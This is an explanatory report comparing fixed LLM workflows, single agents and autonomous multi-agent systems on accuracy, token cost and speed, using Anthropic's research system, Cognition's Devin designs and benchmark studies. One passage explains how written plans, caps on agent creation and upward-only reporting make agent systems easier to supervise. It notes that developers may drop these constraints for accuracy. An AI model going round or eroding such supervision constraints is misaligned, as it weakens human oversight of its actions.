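# Fixed LLM workflows and autonomous multi-agent systems: performance and cost

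## What is being compared and how the gap is measured

A large language model reads text and writes text in reply. To have a model finish a longer job, such as repairing a program or researching a market, developers wrap it in software called a harness, which supplies its tools (web search, a file editor, a command line), instructions, memory and limits. Developers can write out the steps in advance and have the model carry out each one, or they can let the model choose each next step as it works. In systems that give the model the most freedom, it also starts copies of itself and gives each a part of the job.

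Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow a path set in advance by code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The guide recommends using the simplest system that is good enough, because more complex systems often perform better but are slower and cost more. The sizes of the performance gain and the added cost are still in dispute.

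Providers measure and bill a model's use by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. A model's context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that it can take into account at once.

### Four designs, one task

Suppose an investor asks for a report on thirty companies in one industry: what each sells, its revenue last year, who runs it, and how the thirty compare.

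In a *fixed workflow*, people write the order and branches of all model and tool calls in advance. For each company on the investor's list, a program fetches the annual report, then asks the model to extract the figures, write a paragraph, and check the paragraph against the figures, each in a separate call. A last call joins the thirty paragraphs. Every company goes through the same steps, and a developer can estimate the bill before the run starts. But if company seventeen is private and publishes no annual report, the result will be incomplete unless somebody wrote a branch for that case.

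A *single-agent system* gives the whole job to one agent, meaning a language model that uses tools in a loop and chooses its own next step. The agent works in one continuous context, so what it found on company four is still available at company five. If it comes across a trade register that covers half the industry, it can switch to that. But thirty annual reports can overflow the context window, and the harness then has to cut or summarise the early material. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as single-agent if one model does all the planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it reviews its own work. In practice the boundary is not always strict, and the single-agent baseline in *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) can pass web research to a search helper.

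A multi-agent system has two or more agents with separate contexts that pass messages or results. It is an *autonomous multi-agent system* when a model decides at run time which agents to create and what each does. For the investor's request, a lead agent might start ten subagents with three companies each. Each subagent searches in its own context and returns a summary. The lead agent finds two summaries thin, starts two more subagents to fill them in, and writes the report. Another run of the same request might use six subagents or thirty. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the company's research product, which uses this pattern.

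In a *generated workflow*, a model writes a plan or script for the task, and ordinary software executes it as written. For the thirty companies, the script might start one agent per company with the same list of questions, start a second agent to check each answer, and send the answers that pass to a last agent for the write-up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers this as "dynamic workflows", and Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes it as moving the plan into code. The investor gets a plan written for this request and can read it before paying for the run. Company seventeen is again a problem if the script has no branch for it, although the agent assigned to that company can still look for the revenue elsewhere.

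The literature often uses these terms in other senses. In *Building effective agents*, a short commentary on Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everybody else shares their definition. Anthropic classes its "orchestrator-workers" pattern as a workflow, although a central model sets the subtasks during the run. If that model also chooses which workers to start, this report counts the system as an autonomous multi-agent system. The "runtime-generated workflow" of Fu and colleagues also counts as one, because its controller can create agents during the task.

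A system with many agents is not necessarily autonomous. The frameworks that made multi-agent systems popular in 2023 mostly set the agents' roles in advance. CAMEL gives two agents fixed roles, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, and their designers chose the roles and the order in which work passes between them. In their standard form, these systems are fixed workflows with several agents. AutoGen, also from 2023, is harder to classify because it is a toolkit for building agents that converse, and Fu and colleagues note that the conversation pattern can be fixed or adaptive.

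### Three separate constraints

Discussions of "autonomy" often conflate three things that a developer can allow or forbid separately: a model writing the plan, agents creating other agents, and agents talking to one another. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a guide to choosing among Claude Code's features, treats coordination and communication between workers as separate questions, and they are separate in the products too.

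The systems differ in how the plan is set. When Claude Code delegates to subagents, the model determines the next step turn by turn. In a dynamic workflow, the script determines it, and in a fixed workflow, a developer chose the steps, perhaps months earlier.

Whether an agent can create other agents is often a configuration setting. OpenClaw, an agent program, has a maximum depth and gives the tools for starting further agents only to agents that have not reached it. Kno2gether, a publisher of third-party guides, reports that on 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code's subagents could start other subagents, down to a depth of five. Until then, Anthropic's documentation had described subagents as unable to do this.

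Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes subagents that usually work alone and return only a summary to the conversation that started them. In the "agent teams" described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates message each other directly and can pick up tasks from a shared list. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and leaves it off by default. Once a user turns it on, any subagent the model gives a name starts as a teammate, so a team can form without anyone asking for one.

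Some systems relax one of these constraints and keep another. In a typical debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, but people set the number of agents and rounds in advance. In the reverse case, a lead agent plans the work and its subagents don't communicate with each other. Because people fix the plan in a debate, an experiment on debate gives little evidence on whether a model should write the plan.

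| Design | Who writes the plan | May agents create agents? | May agents talk to one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | People, in advance | Not by their own choice | Where the written steps provide for it |
| Single-agent system | The agent, step by step | No | There is only one |
| Autonomous multi-agent system | A model, during the run | Yes, at least the lead agent | In some systems |
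| Generated workflow | A model, before the run | The script starts them | Usually only through the script |

The constraints matter because they make a system easier to supervise. A person can read a written plan before it runs, a cap on creating agents limits how many there are to watch, and agents that only report upwards leave fewer messages to inspect. Developers lose little by keeping the constraints if accuracy drops by only a few points, but a large drop will tempt them to remove the constraints, especially if a competitor does so first.

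### Measures of the gap

The simplest measure is accuracy when every system uses the same model. Fu and colleagues ran one agent and six multi-agent systems, five of them with fixed procedures, all on GPT-4.1 with common tools and scoring, so no system had a better model. The comparison did not hold spending equal, because they limited the steps in each run of the underlying agent but let each system run the agent as many times as its design required. The extreme case was ChatEval, in which agents with set roles discuss an answer. It used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 74.94%, compared with the single agent's 76.65%.

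An equal-budget comparison gives both systems the same number of tokens. This matters because almost any system does better with more tries, so if a team beats a single agent while using four times as many tokens, the extra tokens alone may explain the result. Kim and colleagues come close to this standard by matching the maximum total number of iterations, so each agent in a team gets fewer turns than a single agent working alone. But iterations vary in length, so the two systems may still use different numbers of tokens.

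Cost per solved task is the average spending per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts. When a paper gives no prices, readers can compute the measure in tokens instead. Figures from Fu and colleagues work out to about 31,000 tokens per correct answer for the single agent and about 137,000 for ChatEval. Tokens are only a rough guide to money, because a developer can run subagents on a cheaper model than the lead agent.

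An invented example shows where the measures part company. A fixed workflow costs $0.50 per attempt and solves 60% of its tasks. An autonomous system costs $2.00 per attempt and solves 75%. Then

- the workflow costs $0.50 / 0.60 = $0.83 per solved task;
- the autonomous system costs $2.00 / 0.75 = $2.67 per solved task;
- each additional solved task costs ($2.00 − $0.50) / (0.75 − 0.60) = $10.

A buyer choosing between the two should look at the cost of each additional solved task. On a hundred tasks, the workflow costs $50 and solves 60, while the autonomous system costs $200 and solves 75, so the 15 extra solutions cost $150, or $10 each. If a solved task is worth $5, the autonomous system still brings in more than it costs, but switching to it from the workflow loses money because each extra solution costs more than it is worth. If a solved task is worth $500, the price difference hardly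 matters.

Comparing the systems at equal budgets can reverse the result in the same invented example. For $2.00 the workflow can make four attempts. If the attempts failed independently and a reliable check, such as a test suite, picked out a correct result whenever there was one, the workflow would succeed on 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, of tasks. Both assumptions are generous, because a workflow with no branch for private companies will fail on company seventeen every time, and a market report has no test suite. Still, the calculation explains why critics of multi-agent results first ask how much the baseline was allowed to spend.

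Elapsed time can fall even as cost rises. If ten subagents each work for six minutes side by side, the research takes six minutes instead of the hour one agent would need, but the token bill is no smaller. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. That figure compares parallel with sequential work, not autonomous with fixed plans, and a fixed workflow can also run in parallel, for example by processing thirty companies at once.

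### Percentage points and relative change

In the invented example, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15 percentage points. This is also a relative gain of 25%, since 15 is a quarter of 60, and a 37.5% reduction in failures, which fall from 40% to 25%. All three descriptions are correct, so an author who wants to promote a system can choose the most favorable one.

Reporting a gap as a relative change instead of in percentage points can change which of two effects looks larger. Kim and colleagues compared one agent with teams whose layout the researchers had set, so their results bear on the number and arrangement of agents and do not test a fixed plan against one the model makes. On a set of financial analysis tasks, a team under a central coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. On PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in Minecraft, a team whose members worked without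 contact lowered it from 0.568 to 0.170. They report these changes as +80.8% and −70.0%, which makes the gain look larger, but in percentage points the loss is larger, at 39.8 compared with 28.2. Readers cannot convert a relative change into points if the baseline is not published.

### The benchmarks that recur

Much of the evidence comes from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. GAIA contains multi-step assistant tasks that require searching, reading files and using other tools; its validation set has 165 tasks at three difficulty levels. In SWE-bench, a system must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and researchers often use a screened subset called SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, including system administration, security work and training machine-learning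 models.

Kim and colleagues object that most evaluations of multi-agent systems use questions a model can answer in one step, such as school mathematics or short programming exercises, where several agents can correct each other's mistakes by voting. In longer tasks, they argue, agents act on the results of earlier steps, so errors accumulate. The objection partly applies to the main comparison by Fu and colleagues, which pools ten benchmarks. In nine of them, the only working tool was a Python interpreter, so the pooled scores are better evidence about answering questions than about a job like the investor's report.

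## The case for autonomous multi-agent systems

Advocates of autonomous teams have in mind jobs like the investor's report, where most of the work is finding information. Anthropic made the case at length in June 2025, when it described the system behind Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a user's documents and returns a report with citations. Anthropic sells this product and ran the tests itself, but it was frank about the system's problems and cost.

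### Why a model should divide the work

Anthropic first argues that nobody can write out the steps of open-ended research in advance. Researchers change course as they discover things, and agents need the same freedom. In the investor's case, a search on company nine might turn up a pending merger with company twelve, which would change what the report should cover on both. A fixed workflow with no branch for mergers would continue with its original steps. Anthropic concludes that a linear pipeline "cannot handle these tasks".

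A multi-agent system can also read more than a single agent, which has only one context window for all its reading. Anthropic describes search as compressing a large amount of text into a few findings. Each subagent does this in its own window and passes only the important findings to the lead agent. In a hypothetical case where ten subagents each read 150,000 tokens and return 2,000, the team reads 1.5 million tokens, but the lead agent has to hold only 20,000. Separate windows also mean that if one subagent pursues a poor line of search early on, the others don't follow it.

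The last reason is speed, because subagents can search in parallel. Anthropic also compares multi-agent systems to human societies, which became far more capable through coordination while individuals changed much less. The analogy may be a fair reason to expect some gain from teams of agents, but it doesn't show how large that gain would be.

None of these reasons, taken alone, applies only to autonomous multi-agent systems. Research is unpredictable, which favors an agent over a fixed workflow, but a single agent can also change course. A fixed workflow can also use separate contexts and parallel work. The case for letting a model create agents during the run is strongest when nobody knows the parts of the job until the search has begun. For example, an investor who names thirty companies has already divided the work, but if the investor asks which small firms threaten a market leader,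 the system must find the firms before it can assign them to agents.

Simon Willison (2025) wrote the next day, in a weblog post titled *Anthropic*, that he was now "sold on multi-agent LLM systems". Until then he had wondered why anyone would run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt to a leading model usually produced something useful. The detailed engineering account changed his mind, and he saw the main benefit as getting around the 200,000-token context limit. He reported no test of his own, and a fixed workflow can also provide that benefit. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, took the opposite view that same month, objecting that agents with separate contexts make conflicting decisions.

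### How the research system works

Anthropic released example prompts with its account of the system. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, a Chinese translation of the account, reprinted the prompts in English. These prompts may differ in detail from the ones the product runs, but they show how the work proceeds.

The lead agent first classifies the question. Some questions need several angles on one issue, such as what caused the 2008 financial crisis. Others, like the one about the thirty companies, split into independent parts, and some need only a quick lookup, such as the population of Tokyo. The lead agent then plans the research and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the harness truncates the context once it passes 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan along with other early material.

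Next the lead agent starts its subagents, typically three at once. It gives each an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task so that subagents don't duplicate each other's work. Each subagent sets itself a budget of tool calls and starts with short, broad searches. After each result, it assesses what it has found and what is missing, then narrows its next query. When it has enough, it sends its findings to the lead agent.

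The lead agent waits for the whole batch of subagents to finish. In the June 2025 version, it could not redirect a subagent while waiting, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and one slow search could hold up the entire run. After the batch finishes, the lead agent reads the findings and decides whether to start more subagents, change its strategy or stop. In an example from the prompts, the lead agent is asked to compare the tax systems of EU countries and first sends one subagent to fetch a current list of members. It waits for the list before choosing what to compare and starting four more subagents, one for each region of Europe.

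When further searching would add little, the lead agent writes the report itself, without citations. A separate citation agent receives the report and the source documents and marks which source supports each claim.

### What people had already decided

Developers fixed much of this process in advance. Every run ends with a citation step, in which the citation agent may add citations but may not alter the text. Developers warn the agent in its prompt that its output will be compared with the original and rejected if anything else has changed. The lead agent must write the report itself, and it must start at least one subagent, even for a trivial question.

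The prompts reprinted by ArthurChiao also tell the lead agent how many subagents suit which query, with three as the default:

| Complexity of the query | Subagents | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | This year's tax deadline |
| Standard | 2–3 | A comparison of the top three cloud providers |
| Medium | 3–5 | The effect of AI on healthcare |
| High | 5–10, at most 20 | Birthplaces and ages of the Fortune 500 chief executives |

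These numbers are instructions, which a model can misjudge or ignore, and the prompt allows more than twenty subagents if "strictly necessary". The limit on each subagent is firmer because, according to the subagent's prompt, the harness shuts down any subagent that goes past 20 tool calls or about 100 sources. That prompt lists tools for searching, reading and calculating but none for starting agents, so subagents seem unable to start their own.

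The system still counts as an autonomous multi-agent system, but its lead agent makes decisions within a structure that people designed. The results are evidence for autonomy combined with that structure, and they don't show how well a team of agents would perform without it.

### The 90.2% gain

Anthropic tested a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, as subagents. On an internal research evaluation, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. When asked to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the correct answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

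The 90.2% gain is relative, and Anthropic published neither the single agent's score nor the team's. If scores ran from 0 to 1, as they did for the model Anthropic used as a grader, the single agent scored at most 1 / 1.902, or about 0.53, because anything higher would put the team above 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.95 would be a gain of 45 percentage points. But if the single agent scored 0.10, the team would score only 0.19, and few buyers would pay much for a gain of nine points.

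Outsiders can't check the evaluation because Anthropic has not released the questions or said how many there were. The company says it began testing with about 20 queries and later used a language model to grade hundreds of outputs, but it doesn't say whether either sample produced the 90.2% figure. The model graded the outputs on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible tool use.

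The effort that went into each system's prompts could also account for part of the gap. Anthropic says that early in development, a small change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. That 50-point gain is larger than a 90.2% relative improvement can be on a scale from 0 to 1. If the engineers spent much longer tuning the multi-agent system's prompts than the single agent's, the comparison would favor the multi-agent system, and readers can't tell from the published account whether they did. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, describes developers who spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that better prompting of one agent achieved equivalent results.

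The most serious gap is that Anthropic reports no equal-budget comparison, so extra spending may account for much of the gain. Researchers have since run such comparisons on other systems.

The test also didn't include a fixed workflow, so the result is evidence that a team organized by a model beat one agent on research questions, but it is little evidence about whether a model, rather than a fixed workflow, should do the organizing. The board-member question looks well suited to a fixed workflow, because the index's membership is public and a program could fetch the list and start one search per company.

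An outside test from about the same time found a much smaller gain. FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM-assisted web research* (2025) reports scores for eleven commercial research tools on questions its staff had carefully answered beforehand. Claude Research did only slightly better than Claude 3.7 with ordinary web search, and the difference was within the noise. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's figure, because FutureSearch ran 66 task instances only once each, apparently neither Claude product could read PDF files, and the test predated the Claude 4 models that Anthropic used.

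FutureSearch also found that its own simple agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, noticeably beat Claude Research. That agent could search inside documents, which probably explains part of its lead. Still, a difference in tools apparently outweighed whatever the more elaborate product added. When FutureSearch later tested the same kind of simple agent with Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the two models performed about equally well, so Anthropic's team probably lost little by using Sonnet, the smaller model, for its subagents.

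### Tokens as the explanation

According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests the ability to find obscure facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If tokens explain 80% of it, predicting each score from the tokens used leaves errors with only a fifth of the original variance. In a simple straight-line fit, that corresponds to a very high correlation of about 0.89. Tool calls and the choice of model may account for more than the other 15 points, because an agent that makes more tool calls also uses more tokens, and when tokens enter the analysis first, any shared effect is attributed to them.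 Anthropic did not publish the data or explain whether each data point was a single run, a different budget or a different system.

Anthropic takes the finding as support for its design, since extra context windows let a system use more tokens. But the finding concerns total token use, which can also be high with one agent. In *IterResearch* (2025), a single agent's performance on BrowseComp kept improving as its developers allowed it more steps. It generated about 376,000 tokens per question on average, not counting the web pages it read, which is nearly twice the length at which the harness truncates the context of Anthropic's lead agent. A single agent can evidently use more than one window's worth of tokens over a long run, so the need to use more tokens is not by itself a reason to add agents.

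The link between token use and success may not extend far beyond search. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that higher token use did not make coding agents more successful. The study covered eight models and 500 SWE-bench tasks, with four runs of each, according to the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026). Accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost, and token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. One plausible reason for the difference between search and coding is that an agent looking for an obscure fact gets another chance with each page it reads, while a coding agent that has misunderstood a fault can keep using tokens without getting closer to a fix.

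Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. The figures all come from 2025 models, and the gain from using a team of agents may differ with 2026 models.

### What it costs in tokens and time

In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. A multi-agent system therefore uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent (15 / 4).

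Setting this beside the 90.2% gives a rough idea of value for money. Suppose that the evaluation score is the share of tasks solved and that the ratio of 3.75 held during the evaluation. Then

- the team uses 3.75 / 1.902 = 1.97 times as many tokens per solved task as the single agent;
- each additional solved task takes (3.75 − 1) / (1.902 − 1) = 3.05 times the tokens that the single agent needs per solved task.

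On these assumptions, a team is worth using if an extra answer is worth at least three times what a single agent's answer costs. Many research questions would easily meet that threshold. Relative to a single agent's, the team's cost in money would be lower than its token use suggests, because Sonnet 4 is cheaper per token than Opus 4.

Both assumptions are doubtful, however. The multiples of 4 and 15 describe typical use, and people may bring harder questions to a research system than to a single agent, which would explain some of the extra tokens. In January 2026 Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing equivalent tasks, and estimated that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. It attributed the overhead to context duplicated across agents, messages between agents, and summaries at each handoff. The ratio of 3.75 is near the bottom of that range. If the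 ratio were 10 and the gain in score stayed the same, each additional solved task would take about ten times the tokens that a single agent needs per solved task.

Ratios of agent to chat token use are even harder to generalize. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that agentic coding uses 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat, while Anthropic reports 4 times for agents in general. The choice of typical chat and typical task evidently affects these ratios more than the system's design does, so Anthropic's figure of 15 times for multi-agent systems is best read as a description of its own traffic.

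The time saving of up to 90% needs a similar qualification, because it came from two changes to early agents that searched one step at a time. The changes had the lead agent launch three to five subagents together and each subagent use three or more tools at once. Three subagents using three tools each can run nine operations at once, which would cut the time by eight ninths, or 89%, if the operations overlapped perfectly. The reported figure is therefore close to the most that the smallest version of this arrangement could save, which fits its description as an upper limit.

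A team of agents does not necessarily finish sooner than a single agent. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that multi-agent systems often take longer overall because they do so much more computation, and that the main benefit of parallel work is "thoroughness, not speed". Parallel subagents get through a given amount of reading much faster than one agent would, but a team usually takes on far more reading. A buyer who would have been content with the single agent's shorter search may save no time by using a team.

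### Early failures and stated limits

In the first versions, Anthropic saw lead agents start fifty subagents for simple queries, agents search endlessly for sources that did not exist, and agents distract one another with constant updates. Some kept going after they had enough material. The lead agent's instructions to its subagents were often too short. When it asked them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Human testers also noticed that the agents chose pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers.

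Anthropic's main remedy was to rewrite the prompts, adding the rules on how many subagents to use, the detailed task descriptions and the guidance on judging sources. Anthropic calls these heuristics and prefers them to rigid rules, but they are still decisions that people made in advance instead of leaving them to the model. This complicates the case for autonomy, because the system was reliable partly because the lead agent had less to work out for itself.

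Small changes to the lead agent could still alter the subagents' behavior unpredictably, and two runs of the same prompt could take different paths. When users complained that the system had missed obvious information, the engineers could not see why until they recorded each run in full. They also added checkpoints from which a run could resume, since an error late in a long run would otherwise waste the work done before it.

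Anthropic said such systems suit only tasks valuable enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens. In June 2025, it considered them a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another. It put most coding in that group because it judged that coding offered fewer parts that could run in parallel and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Kim and colleagues later found a similar divide in controlled tests, where teams did much better on tasks that could run in parallel and worse on sequential ones.

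By January 2026 Anthropic had become more cautious. It wrote that developers often used several agents where one would do better, and that teams consistently did better in three situations: when irrelevant material from one subtask clutters the context for the next, when parts of the job can run in parallel, and when the work calls for specialized tools or instructions, for example because a single agent has twenty or more tools and struggles to choose among them. Outside these situations, the company expected the drawbacks of coordination to outweigh the benefits. It added that newer methods of condensing a long context were already easing the limit on what one agent could remember, the limit that had done the most to persuade Willison. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), written in April for developers who had already settled on several agents, repeats the advice to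 start simple from the company's 2024 guide.

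## The case for keeping one agent in charge

Cognition sells Devin, an agent that works on programming requests largely unattended. In June 2025, the day before Anthropic described its multi-agent research system, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan advised developers against building such systems. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that agents working side by side give fragile results because none of them knows enough about what the others have seen and decided. His examples come from software, where the parts of a job have to fit together exactly.

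### The Flappy Bird example

Yan imagines asking an agent to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent starts one subagent to build the moving background and another to build the bird. The first misunderstands and draws scenery like that of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched parts.

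Yan thinks sending both subagents the user's original request is not enough in a real product, because the user has usually exchanged several messages with the agent, and the agent has often run tools before deciding how to split the job. Any of that can change what a subtask means, so he wants agents to share the full record of their work. In an interview that year, written up in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, he compared delegation to a game of telephone, in which details are lost each time someone passes the message on.

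Even when two subagents start with the full record, they may return a bird and a background for the game in different visual styles if they can't see each other's work. Nobody specified a style, so each subagent picked one. Yan argues more generally that every action involves unstated decisions, which parallel agents can make differently. In programming, these decisions include which existing code to imitate and how to handle unusual inputs. More context at the start can't fully solve this, because the agents make many of the decisions only as they work.

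Yan objects to parallel work in separate contexts, whether a developer or an agent planned it, so the argument also applies to some fixed workflows. If a developer's workflow generates the bird and the background in two simultaneous calls, the results can clash in the same way.

### One agent with a compressed history

Yan's default design is a single-agent system. The agent builds the background first, and its choice of style is still in its context when it builds the bird. This takes longer because nothing runs in parallel, and a very large job eventually fills the context window. For such jobs, Yan adds another model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. He calls this hard to get right, and Cognition trained a small model specifically for it. A summary that omits the chosen style would bring back the original problem, because the agent may then choose a different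 one.

In the jxnl.co interview, Yan described planning as another way of managing context, since an agent that commits to a structure early has less to re-explain later. Devin spends a lot of time reading code and writing a plan before it starts. It also reports its confidence in the plan, so the user can decide how closely to watch it.

Yan supports his advice with two examples. As of June 2025, Claude Code's subagents usually only answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. This kept the text of their searches out of the main agent's context without letting them make decisions about the code. The second example is from 2024, when many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 a single model more often did both jobs. But large models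 had also become better at editing files, which would have encouraged the change anyway.

Cognition had not always followed this advice. Its *Sept 24 Product Update* (2024) announced MultiDevin, in which one manager Devin gave tasks to as many as ten workers. Yan's post nine months later doesn't mention MultiDevin. He did expect agents to collaborate eventually, once they got better at communicating with people.

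### What Yan changed in 2026

Yan (April 2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had begun to deploy multi-agent systems that worked. Use of Devin among its largest customers had grown about eightfold in six months, and managing and reviewing so many agents had become a bottleneck. He still rejected swarms of agents that write in parallel. He said that in the designs that worked, one agent made the changes while others contributed judgement.

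One of these designs adds a reviewer. When Devin finishes a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program, a separate agent called Devin Review checks it for bugs. It catches an average of 2 bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. The two agents often go through several rounds of review, so most bugs are fixed before a person opens the pull request.

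The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent beforehand, which seems to conflict with Yan's earlier advice to share everything. He explains that a reviewer given only the changes has to work out what the code does, and may question an instruction that the coding agent followed, such as a request for an insecure design. The reviewer's context is also short, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. The coding agent, which has the user's instructions, then decides which of the reported bugs to act on. The coding agent therefore still has the full history when it writes code, and the reviewer doesn't need that history because it doesn't change the code.

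Yan doesn't report how many of the bugs were false alarms. He also doesn't compare the reviewer with a coding agent that uses the same number of tokens to check its own work, so the figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from a clean context and how much from checking the code again.

Another pattern, which Yan calls the "smart friend", is meant to save money. A cheap, fast model does the work and consults a stronger one when the task gets difficult. Cognition tried this in October 2025, using its own SWE-1.5 model for the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser, but the pairing closed only a small part of the performance gap between the two models. SWE-1.5 was bad at detecting when it needed help and at choosing what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted, and Yan now sees this as a problem to solve through training.

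Cognition found some partial remedies. The weaker model can send its whole context instead of selected extracts, along with a broad question such as what to do next. If the stronger model needs a file that the weaker one never opened, it should reply with an instruction to read the file and consult it again, because otherwise the stronger model tends to guess. Developers can also require at least one consultation per task, or one for every merge conflict, where two sets of changes can't be combined automatically. Yan reports, without giving figures, that the pattern worked well between two strong models, Claude and GPT, when the working agent could pass each subtask to whichever was better at it.

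In the last pattern, a manager splits a large job among child agents. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), each child is a full Devin on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a terminal and browser. The child can test its changes before reporting back. The manager assigns the work, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. It can also message or stop a child during the task, which the lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 system could not do.

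Yan says this took more work than Cognition expected. Manager agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't studied, and acted as if their child agents had the same information they did. Child agents didn't pass on findings that others needed. Cognition was still working on all of these problems in April 2026.

Yan calls unstructured swarms, in which agents negotiate with one another in arbitrary networks, "mostly a distraction". Cognition let Devins message any other Devin and start new ones, and the result was chaotic, according to *The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Yan. By contrast, a single Devin did surprisingly well when left for a long time to rebuild a Windows-like operating system as a demonstration. Other developers have used large numbers of agents to build a web browser and a C compiler. Yan objects that such projects have a simple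 test of success, which most real software lacks, but the same objection applies to Cognition's operating system.

### Reading, writing and the manager

Soon after Cognition and Anthropic published their 2025 posts, LangChain (2025) argued that both had found that success depends on giving each agent the right context. LangChain's post also promotes its own tools for building agents. It attributed the companies' disagreement to the fact that Anthropic's system mostly reads while Cognition's mostly writes, and reading is easier to divide among agents. If two subagents return conflicting facts, the lead agent has a question to settle, but if they write conflicting code, somebody has to reconcile two pieces of software that may not work together. Anthropic's system fits this account, since its subagents only gather material and the lead agent writes the report.

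But reading also involves unstated decisions. In the investor's report, one subagent might give revenue for the calendar year and another for the financial year, making the comparison wrong without any visible conflict. Such an error is usually easy to fix once somebody notices it, because the lead agent can request the figure again.

The manager pattern is a harder test of LangChain's distinction, because child Devins do write. Cognition suggests using them to replace one icon library with another throughout a program, or to convert old components to a newer style in independent batches. It hasn't published success rates for these jobs, but its instructions show that it thinks the work must be split into independent parts. *Dynamic Workflows*, Cognition's documentation for a related feature, requires parallel agents that write on a shared machine to have "strictly non-overlapping files or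 directories". Cognition advises users to keep tightly coupled work in a plain session.

These conditions suggest that writing can be divided when the parts don't depend on one another's decisions. Whether a job involves reading or writing is a reasonable first guess at whether it can be divided, but a large, repetitive code migration may divide better than a research question in which each finding changes what to look for next. Yan says writes stay single-threaded in all his designs, but the manager pattern lets several child Devins write at once, so the rule in practice is closer to one writer for each part of the code.

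Giving agents separate files doesn't guarantee that their work is independent. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping copies of the prices, and changes the existing update function to discard a price's copy when that price changes. Another agent, unaware of this, adds a function that changes many prices directly in the database. Each change works alone and the two merge without a conflict, but the combined program can return an old price.

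### Tests from outside Cognition

Yan's account describes one vendor's experience with a product it sells. He reports no costs and no controlled comparison between his designs and a single Devin. Cognition warns in its documentation that a dynamic workflow can consume far more than a single session, but doesn't say how much more. Academic researchers have since tested some of Yan's claims.

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks. Each agent added one feature to the same program, and the two features were compatible but usually touched the same code. The agents worked separately but could message each other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents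 agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, the kind of unstated decision Yan had warned about.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, came closer to testing his designs. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of programming requests. In 50 pairs, the requests called for incompatible edits to the same code, although a joint solution existed. In the other 35, the two pieces of new code had to follow the same interface convention, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. Token use in the table is relative to the single agent's and weighted roughly by price.

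| Arrangement | Conflicting edits: solved | Tokens | Shared interface: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Lead agent with a subagent for each request | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
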